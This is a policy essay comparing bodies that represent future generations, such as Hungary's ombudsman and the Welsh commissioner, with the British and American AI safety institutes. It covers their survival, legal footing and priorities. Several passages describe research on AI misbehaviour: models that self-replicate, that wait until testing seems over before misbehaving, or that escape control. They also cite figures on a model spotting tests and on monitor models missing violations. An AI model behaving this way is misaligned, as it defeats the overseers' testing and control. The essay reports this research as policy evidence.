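Hungary's office had broader support at the start. Campaigners had worked for it for years, and parliament approved it almost unanimously in 2007, after supporters agreed to narrow its mandate from justice between generations to the environment. The first ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, interpreted "environmental" broadly. He had about 35 staff, mostly lawyers, and a budget of just under €1 million.

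His powers were unusually strong. He could take cases to court, demand confidential information from businesses, and suspend administrative decisions that harmed the environment while their legality was reviewed. In his first 18 months, his office handled 422 complaints and opened 271 investigations. One of its early successes was stopping a planning change in Budapest that would have increased building and pollution.

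The alliance led by Viktor Orbán won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 and wrote a new constitution. At the end of 2011 it merged Hungary's four specialist commissioners into one office under a Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, and the ombudsman for future generations became one of that commissioner's deputies. Fülöp, who held the post, resigned in September 2012, well before the end of his six-year term. He had also been in conflict with a wealthy supporter of the government.

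Jones and colleagues write that the reform vastly reduced the office's powers and mandate, while Rose and Hoffmann say that both are formally much the same. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile if what the office works on is considered separately from its authority to act. The deputy still works on the environment and future generations, and the new constitution still provides for the post. But the deputy needs the commissioner's agreement to use its powers, depends on the commissioner for staff and money, and can reach the government only through the commissioner. The deputy also lacks the rights to go to court and to suspend decisions that the separate ombudsman had.

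*Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (Rose, 2024) scores such offices on 21 features that give them formal influence, such as legal basis and access to parliament. The old ombudsman had 19 and the deputy has 13, so by this measure the office lost about a third of its formal influence. The score doesn't include independence, which was arguably the bigger loss.

It is harder to say how far the government was targeting this office in particular, because the other specialist commissioners also lost their separate offices in the merger. Jones and colleagues think that Fülöp's interventions against private and government interests probably also created pressure to weaken him. They date the office's end to 2011 in one place and 2012 in another, perhaps because Fülöp stayed on for some months after losing his independence.

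### The bodies that survived

Finland's Committee for the Future is now 33 years old. Jones and colleagues say it has enough power to have an effect but too little to provoke a serious challenge. Its members are politicians from all parties, and two of them later became prime minister, so the people best placed to close it have often taken part in its work. This arrangement also makes the committee somewhat mild. It works by consensus and seldom proposes specific resolutions that challenge the government, and Rose and Hoffmann judge its influence on particular laws to be weak.

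The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales marked the office's tenth anniversary in February 2026 with a list of policies it had influenced, from the school curriculum to river pollution. Its deputy commissioner, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, told Kopča that public bodies speak more honestly to an office that cannot punish them. She also said that the office had recently taken a 5% budget cut and lost a fifth of its workforce. Labour led the Welsh Government throughout those ten years, whereas every closure that Rose studied happened close to a change of government.

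AISI began under a Conservative prime minister and continued under two Labour ones, and its American counterpart passed from Joe Biden's administration to Donald Trump's. In July 2026 two people familiar with the American centre told Transformer that it was still testing models and doing research as it had under Biden, despite the White House's interventions.

| Body | Period of work | Years by December 2026 | What happened to it |
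|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli commissioner | 2001–2006 | 5 | Job left empty, then abolished |
| Hungarian ombudsman | 2008–2011 | 3½ | Demoted to deputy |
| Hungarian deputy | Since 2012 | Almost 15 | Works under another commissioner |
| Finnish committee | Since 1993 | 33 | Permanent since 2000 |
| Welsh commissioner | Since 2016 | Almost 11 | On its second commissioner |
| AISI | Since 2023 | 3 | One change of name and a new parent department |
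| CAISSI | Since 2023 | 3 | Two changes of name; most public reports stopped |

Counting the years a body has existed on paper can mislead, because it treats a body as a success even if it spent part of that time without regular members. Malta has had a Guardian of Future Generations since 2012, but all its members resigned in April 2015 because they had too little money to do the job, and it did not have a regular membership again until December 2016. It now has €70,000 a year.

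### What the numbers can support

Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, looked for such bodies in every liberal democracy and found 25, of which 16 still existed in 2022. Independent guardians, such as the Israeli and Welsh commissioners, had the worst record, with five of nine closed or demoted. Advisory bodies inside parliaments or governments, such as Finland's committee, did better, with two of six closed. Councils made up of business, union and environmental groups did best, with two of ten closed. Neither the British nor the American AI institute has closed, though the American one has lost enough of its public voice that some people would call it demoted.

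By these figures, bodies inside the system seem to survive better than independent ones, and AI institutes better than both. But if one more of the six internal bodies had closed, half would have gone, which is close to the guardians' record. The bodies also closed for different reasons. Israel's office annoyed legislators, and Hungary's ended under a new constitution. The British government cited budget cuts when it ended its Sustainable Development Commission in 2011. The president of a French council resigned in protest at nuclear tests, and nobody refilled its seats after the first term.

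The institutes' clean record is even weaker evidence, because they are so young. In the comparison of eight independent guardians, which leaves out a temporary Welsh post, Rose found that the four closed ones had lasted 5.5 years on average and that the four survivors had reached an average of 15 years by December 2023. A rough calculation shows how little the institutes' three years prove:

- The eight guardians worked for (4 × 5.5) + (4 × 15) = 82 years in total.
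- Four endings in 82 years is one every 20 years or so, or a risk of about 5% a year.
- The two institutes have worked for 2 × 3 = 6 years in total.
- If they faced the same yearly risk, the chance that both would still be open is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

Even if the two AI institutes were as fragile as independent guardians, both would probably have survived until now. The shortest-lived guardian in the comparison lasted three years, an age the institutes have only just reached. The calculation assumes that the risk of closure is constant and that closures are independent. Neither is quite right, but better assumptions wouldn't make up for having only six years of experience to draw on.

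Rose's main conclusion is that guardians of medium strength last longest, because both the strongest and the weakest closed. This fits the cases, but one of the survivors, the Hungarian deputy, has medium strength only because a government weakened it. That change therefore counts as both the end of a strong guardian and the start of a durable medium one. Without the Hungarian case, the argument rests mainly on Canada and Wales, since Malta's guardian is one of the weakest.

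### Who would object to a closure

There are too few cases to prove why these offices close, but one plausible explanation is that a guardian of future generations asks living people to give something up, such as money, time or a motorway. The office therefore makes enemies among voters, and the future people it benefits cannot vote to defend it when somebody proposes to close it.

General goodwill doesn't seem to be enough to protect these bodies. Hungary's ombudsman started with almost unanimous support in parliament, and Israel's commissioner became more popular with the public over time. According to FDSD, Fülöp later argued that a commissioner needs public legitimacy, gained through participation and consultation. He is probably right, but his own office had handled hundreds of citizens' complaints, and this didn't protect it from a government with two-thirds of the seats.

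The bodies that have survived have more specific supporters. Finnish politicians sit on their country's committee and benefit from it, at least by getting a break from party quarrels. In Wales, public bodies get free advice from the commissioner's office, and three-quarters of those who answered a survey for the Welsh parliament in 2020 and 2021 called it helpful and supportive. A body that helps living people do their jobs has people to defend it, but it may become more of a consultancy than a guardian.

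AI safety institutes have even stronger supporters. Security agencies want to know what models can do in a cyberattack, companies get free testing, and ministers get advice they could not easily buy. If a British government closed AISI, all of them would lose something within months. This may explain why the Trump administration, which disliked much of what the Biden administration had done on AI, changed the American institute's purpose instead of abolishing it.

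But these supporters will mostly defend the parts of an institute that they use. A security agency that relies on classified test results has little reason to object when the public reports stop. An institute can therefore keep its staff and laboratories for decades while it gradually stops doing what present and future generations need from it. This decline would be harder to notice than a vacant post in Jerusalem.

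The explanation also has exceptions. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission had 60 staff, advised the government and had little power to obstruct anyone, yet it closed. A body that obstructs no one may still be the easiest to cut when money is short. The AI safety institutes haven't faced that test, because governments have worried about AI throughout the institutes' short lives.

### Putting the institutes into law

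A statutory basis is meant to make a body harder to close, and FDSD reported that participants in a discussion wanted one for a British commissioner. Rose's comparison of eight guardians provides some support for this reasoning. Four of the six that rested on an act of parliament still exist, while the two without an act have both closed.

The Israeli statute did not require the Speaker of the Knesset to fill a vacancy, and a simple majority could repeal it. Hungary's ombudsman had a basis in the constitution, but that didn't help once one alliance could rewrite the constitution. Finland's committee has lasted longest, though it rests only on parliament's rules of procedure. A law for an AI institute would do more good if it also specified who takes over when the director's post is vacant, because the Israeli office disappeared when its vacancy went unfilled.

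#### The American bills

In 2024, Congress considered two bills to put the American institute into law, and passed neither. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, argued in *US AI Safety Institute codification (FAIIA vs. AIARA)* (2024) that either bill would let staff begin long research projects without fearing that a president would end the institute halfway through. That would benefit anyone interested in long-run harms, which can take years to study.

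The analysis also shows how a law can entrench a body's weaknesses. One of the bills, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, would have let the institute appoint no more than 15 people until 2029. It would also have barred federal and state governments from using what a company told the institute to regulate that company. Congress would have had to pass another law to remove either rule.

The House science committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act in June 2026, but it isn't law yet. It would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress appropriated for 2026, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year. The bill would also commission a study of whether the centre should leave NIST.

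Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. According to Transformer, a House rule was also an obstacle, because it stops such bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chair promised to return to the funding before the bill went further.

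The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan, is more ambitious. It would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license independent auditors, and large developers would have to use one. The draft would also override many state AI laws, a step most Democrats opposed. In mid-July 2026 it was still a discussion draft, not yet introduced, and Transformer thought it had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again.

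According to Transformer, a statute would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre and easier for the centre to attract talented staff. It would do less to prevent problems like those of 2026, because a legally secure centre can still lose its director after four days, and the White House can still ignore its findings.

#### The British calls

Britain has no equivalent bill for AISI. On 7 September 2026, speakers at an event in Parliament called for AISI to be given a statutory footing and for advanced AI to be licensed (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). The Tony Blair Institute had asked for the same footing two years earlier, so people who disagree about whether AISI should have any powers support the idea.

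Ministers have mostly avoided the question of whether to make AISI permanent, rather than rejecting the idea. Clark's July 2025 answer favoured existing regulators and didn't mention the institute. In October 2026 the government began seeking new powers over AI companies, but these concern inspections and would not by themselves make AISI permanent.

At present a prime minister could close AISI with an announcement. If an act established AISI, a government would have to pass a bill to close it, and the debates in both houses would give scientists, security officials and companies time to object.

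## Long-run interests and near-term security

A law that kept AISI open for fifty years would do little for people born in 2100 if its staff worked only on imminent threats such as cyberattacks. The best evidence of these bodies' priorities is what their leaders have written about AI and what they have funded. The relevant details in each document are how far ahead its authors look, which harms they name and whose interests they invoke.

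### From safety to security

When AISI changed its name in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament in a written statement that the new name better reflected what the team had always worked on. He described this as serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the work didn't centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, because his department dealt with bias elsewhere. AISI would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the national security agencies, and would start a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

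Most of these harms are already happening or could happen within a few years. Kyle appealed to the interests of living British citizens, whom he wanted to be safe and to benefit first from AI's wealth. He looked further ahead in only one paragraph. Citing an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He called this one of the risks of tomorrow but gave no date.

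One critic was Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the AI industry. Khlaaf thought the defence partnership meant the government was turning its attention to military and security uses of frontier AI, and warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would clear these systems for use before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted independent testing, insulated from partnerships with industry.

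This criticism is about defence, and Khlaaf's main worry, that flawed models could expose military secrets, is itself about near-term national security. But the criticism can easily be extended to the new criminal misuse team, because AISI has a limited number of testers and the time they spend on fraud reduces the time they have for harms that take decades to appear. The Home Office can ask AISI for help with crime, but nobody in government has the job of making requests on behalf of future generations.

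The usual reply is that loss of human control over AI is both a security matter and a long-run one. If AI systems permanently escaped human control, the security agencies would have failed at their job, and everyone born later would live with the result. A minister who cares only about national security therefore has reason to fund the same research as one who cares about the next century.

AISI's published work mostly supports this reply. The institute released its research agenda on 6 May 2025, according to the trade association techUK (2025), less than three months after the change of name. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* covers six areas of risk: cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime, autonomous systems, human influence and the resilience of society. The autonomous systems team studies whether a model might cause a catastrophe by itself or try to escape human control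 permanently. It borrows methods from nuclear and aviation safety, such as fault trees, in which engineers start with a disaster and work backwards through everything that would have to go wrong to cause it. It has also built 50 tasks that test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. It plans to test for behaviours such as waiting to misbehave until the date suggests that pre-release testing is over.

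The AI Security Institute's alignment team works on making AI systems do what people intend. It wrote in *UK AISI's Alignment Team* that no known technical safeguard is reliable beyond artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

So crime and defence have not pushed out work on loss of control. But the reply covers only harms that look like threats to security. The resilience team, new in 2025, does track some slower harms, such as overreliance on AI and disruption to jobs. None of the six areas clearly addresses DSIT's 2023 warning about unaccountable power in a few hands. The human influence team comes closest, since it studies how AI could manipulate people for political ends. AISI keeps part of its agenda secret, so it may be doing more than this.

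### What AISI has paid for

The Alignment Project, a fund that AISI leads, is probably the best evidence that AISI spends money on the long run. The fund pays for research that may take years to be useful, some of it for systems nobody has built yet. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* let applicants work on how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, or on how to design systems that don't try. It describes the dangers as being to "our collective security", a phrase that could include later generations but doesn't mention them.

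The fund has £27 million, of which £5.6 million comes from OpenAI. According to the AI Security Institute, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and 60 won grants, or about one in 13. A lack of applicants clearly didn't limit the number of grants, though the low success rate doesn't prove that good research went unfunded.

Whether the funding will last is less clear. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. But the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A gap of a year or two would matter more here than in most research, because AISI's team thinks nobody has a reliable solution and its directors think time may be short.

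### The letter of November 2026

The directors put that view to the prime minister in their letter of 29 November. The next day, Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, made up of MPs who chair other Commons committees. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that this seems to be speeding up development and might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

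They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, gives some of the figures behind this:

- AI models led 26% of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.
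- Automated monitoring flagged about 100,000 records of AI agents' work on Anthropic's internal platform, and people read about 50 of them.
- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was in a test in 85% of AISI's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them.
- When the same model monitored another one, it missed 19% of known violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning made the violations look justified.

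DSIT was already warning in 2023 that the ability to build powerful systems was outpacing the ability to make them safe. As a testing institute, AISI can now measure parts of this problem.

The directors were looking only months or a few years ahead, but that doesn't make their letter short-sighted. If people could permanently lose control of AI in 2029, a warning about 2029 is worth more to people in 2129 than a warning about 2100. However, the passages Burnham read refer only to "harm" and don't distinguish harm to the living from harm to later generations, who would benefit from the letter as a by-product.

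The prime minister responded in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and proposed four "guardrails" for an agreement at the G20, the group of large economies that Britain leads in 2027. Under these, humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

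The letter probably put into writing what AISI had already been telling Burnham, and it can't have caused all of this. It arrived on a Sunday, the day before his announcement. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and on the Saturday he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He told the committee that his intervention came from conversations with the companies and other leaders as well as from AISI.

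Burnham also responded more concretely to the near-term threat of cyberattacks than to loss of control. An attack had forced Britain's work and pensions department to take services offline the week before, and Burnham said AI had probably helped the attackers. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported that organisations had told the National Cyber Security Centre about more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham's response to these attacks included a bill before Parliament, a review of every department's defences and a national plan due on 9 December. His response to loss of control consisted of principles and a summit in November 2027, though he accepted that the world could not wait that long. Some funding covered both problems, since £500 million in the Budget was for testing frontier AI as well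 as for cyber defences.

### The commissioner and the UN on AI

AI is one of the areas of focus in *Cymru Can*, the Welsh commissioner's strategy for 2023 to 2030. *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), a summary on a website for public-sector staff, quotes the part about AI. Almost one in five people in Wales lack basic digital skills, and people over 75 are the most excluded. Younger people and women are more at risk from automation. The strategy supports using AI in health care, transport and education, provided this respects human rights, well-being and fairness.

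These concerns are reasonable, and some of them will last. But it is striking that an office for future generations mentions people over 75 but no one born after 2050 when it discusses AI. None of these harms is catastrophic or hard to reverse.

AI features even less in what the office has published since. Before the 2026 Welsh election, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, Derek Walker, highlighted recommendations on nature, public involvement, food, prevention budgets and the living wage from the 2025 report, but none on AI. In the same statement, he told politicians that they spoke for "the millions of people not yet born", including about 360,000 who will be born in the next 20 years. No AI safety institute has described its work in similar terms.

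In July the office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales published *Cymru Can: The Long View*, a briefing for the new Welsh Government that sets out goals for 2050. It mentions AI once, in brackets next to food, as a focus of the mission on the economy. This is only weak evidence of neglect, because the briefing is about the Welsh act itself and others in the series cover particular ministers' subjects.

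The UN Declaration on Future Generations has the longest horizon, since it covers everyone who does not yet exist. In it, governments committed to using new technologies well, reducing their risks through inclusive governance, and narrowing digital divides.

Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo (2025), in *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, complain that nobody had tried to reconcile the Declaration with the Global Digital Compact, which contains most of the member states' commitments on AI. Writing for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, they warn that short-sighted governance of AI could concentrate power in a few hands, and that AI might even threaten the existence of future generations. They propose a global network to inform policy through AI foresight, the systematic study of several possible futures. Their paper connects AI to future people more directly than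 anything from AISI or the commissioner, but as a think tank's work it is not binding.

Yusuf and colleagues list the appointment of a Special Envoy for Future Generations among the UN's initiatives but give no example of the envoy's work on AI. Their brief appeared only six months after the Declaration, so this is little cause for criticism. Proposing how governments should apply the Declaration to AI would fit the envoy's role well.

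| Document | How far ahead it looks | AI harms it names | Whose interests it invokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle's statement, February 2025 | "Tomorrow", without a date | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse, models acting by themselves | British citizens, and allies |
| AISI's research agenda, May 2025 | Mostly the near future, but includes permanent loss of control | Misuse, loss of control, manipulation, disruption of society | The British public, and governments |
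| Alignment Project, 2025–26 | Systems more capable than today's | AI systems taking dangerous actions | "Our collective security" |
| AISI directors' letter, November 2026 | The next few generations of models | AI advancing faster than people can control it | Nobody in particular, in the passages Burnham read |
| *Cymru Can* strategy, from 2023 | 2030 | Digital exclusion, lack of skills, automation | Over-75s, younger people and women in Wales |
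| Future Generations Report 2025, highlighted recommendations | From two years to an undated long term | None | People in Wales, now and later |
| *The Long View*, July 2026 | 2050 | None | People in Wales today and "those yet to be born" |
| Declaration on Future Generations, September 2024 | No limit | General risks of new technologies, digital divides | People who do not yet exist |

Writers who name the gravest harms from AI hardly mention future people, and those who speak for future people name mild harms from AI or none. This gap matters little when the same work protects everybody, as preventing a catastrophe does, but it matters more when something is good for people now and bad for people later, or the reverse.

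### A system that passes every safety test

Suppose a government uses an AI system to collect taxes, assign police officers and draft laws. AISI has tested the underlying model, which refuses to help with weapons, doesn't hack anything and does exactly what its authorised users ask. Services improve and taxes fall. But ministers no longer need thousands of officials, any of whom could once have refused an illegal order or told a journalist about it. Over the next twenty years, the small group that controls the system uses it to spot and weaken every serious opponent early. The group then passes control to successors it has chosen.

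Many people alive at the start would get a decade or more of good government out of this, but people born later would get rulers they could not remove. The two groups' interests partly overlap, since a voter who is 25 at the start will probably live long enough to regret it. But by the time enough voters regret it, they may no longer be able to reverse it.

AISI would find nothing wrong in its tests, because the system works as its owners intend. Progress on alignment could make this outcome easier to bring about, since an obedient system is a better tool for whoever controls it. Kanishka Narayan, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, described alignment research as a search for systems that "operate according to our goals". Burnham's first guardrail is similarly that AI does what "we" want. Neither explained who "we" are, although the danger in this case comes entirely from who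 controls the system.

A sensible security measure could also do harm by concentrating power. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". This would reduce the number of criminals who can use a dangerous model, but fewer people would hold the power the model gives, and somebody would have to decide who counts as good.

AISI's staff might notice parts of the problem. The resilience team could record how heavily the state had come to depend on one system, and the human influence team could detect attempts to manipulate voters. But neither team is responsible for asking whether citizens in 2060 will still be able to change their government, and both work for the government that bought the system.

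The commissioner would be more likely to notice the whole pattern, because the Welsh act requires public bodies to involve people in decisions and to think about the long term. If a Welsh health board bought such a system, the commissioner could review the decision and ask who could switch it off in 30 years. If the British government bought it, the commissioner could object but would have no authority. The UN could draw on the warning from Yusuf and colleagues, but its members are governments, and some of them would like to have such a system.

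If AISI objected, it would be more likely than the commissioner to be heard, but it would have to tell a prime minister that his own purchase was the danger. The commissioner could object more easily, but the prime minister could more safely ignore the objection. Either objection would probably matter only if opposition parties, courts or journalists took it up in the first few years, while they still had some power to act on it.

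### A delay that costs people now

In August 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about the ability to slow frontier AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the letter and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories saw a real risk that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The downsides of slowing development would fall mainly on people alive now, who would wait longer for new medicines and higher incomes.

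A made-up example shows when the living and later generations would disagree about a delay. Suppose governments hold back a new class of models for two years, and that these models would have prevented 200,000 deaths a year by speeding up medical research. The delay costs 400,000 lives. In return, researchers get two more years to improve oversight, which slightly lowers the chance of human extinction. The delay breaks even when the expected number of lives saved is also 400,000:

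- Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, it has to lower the chance of extinction by 400,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 1 in 20,000.
- Counting another 100 billion people who might live over the next several centuries, it has to lower the chance by 400,000 ÷ 108 billion, or 1 in 270,000.

If the delay lowers the risk by more than 1 in 20,000, it is worth having even for the living alone. If it lowers the risk by less than 1 in 270,000, it isn't worth having even when later generations are counted. In between, the living would be better off without the delay, but skipping it would leave later generations at greater risk. At 1 in 100,000, for example, the delay would save 80,000 living people on average, far fewer than the number lost to the delay, but more than a million people when later generations are included.

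The disagreement gets much larger if the models could cure ageing, as Bostrom supposes. About 60 million people die each year, so up to 120 million people could die because of a two-year delay. The delay would then have to lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today, but by only about 0.1 points if future people also count.

The arithmetic counts people who are never born as lives lost, which many philosophers reject. If they are right, the disagreement over extinction mostly disappears. It remains for disasters that leave future people much worse off, such as a permanent loss of control over AI that humanity survives.

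AISI measures how well people can oversee the models, so it would notice the danger that a delay is meant to reduce. Its directors' letter already contains most of the case for slowing down. But none of Burnham's four guardrails is a delay, and he told the committee that AI would bring huge gains for society within ten years, starting with health research. His voters include people waiting for the treatments that research could produce. AISI could probably get a delay considered by showing that living people were in serious danger. If the delay were worthwhile only because of later generations, AISI's mandate would give it no reason to argue for one.

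The Welsh commissioner's mandate provides a reason to slow AI development, but the commissioner would have to rely on AISI's estimate of the risk and persuade the UK government, which has no duty to reply to the office. Welsh ministers do have that duty, but they have mostly declined to move money from urgent care to prevention, and a delay to new medicines would be harder to ask for. A UN envoy could at least address many governments at once, which matters because a country that slowed down alone might fall behind.

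So far, governments have mostly heard about the pace of AI from people who work for AI companies. Burnham told MPs that some of them had called for intervention because they feared AI was accelerating without guardrails. They know the technology better than almost anyone, but their employers would bear much of the commercial cost of a delay and could stop supporting one when a rival caught up.
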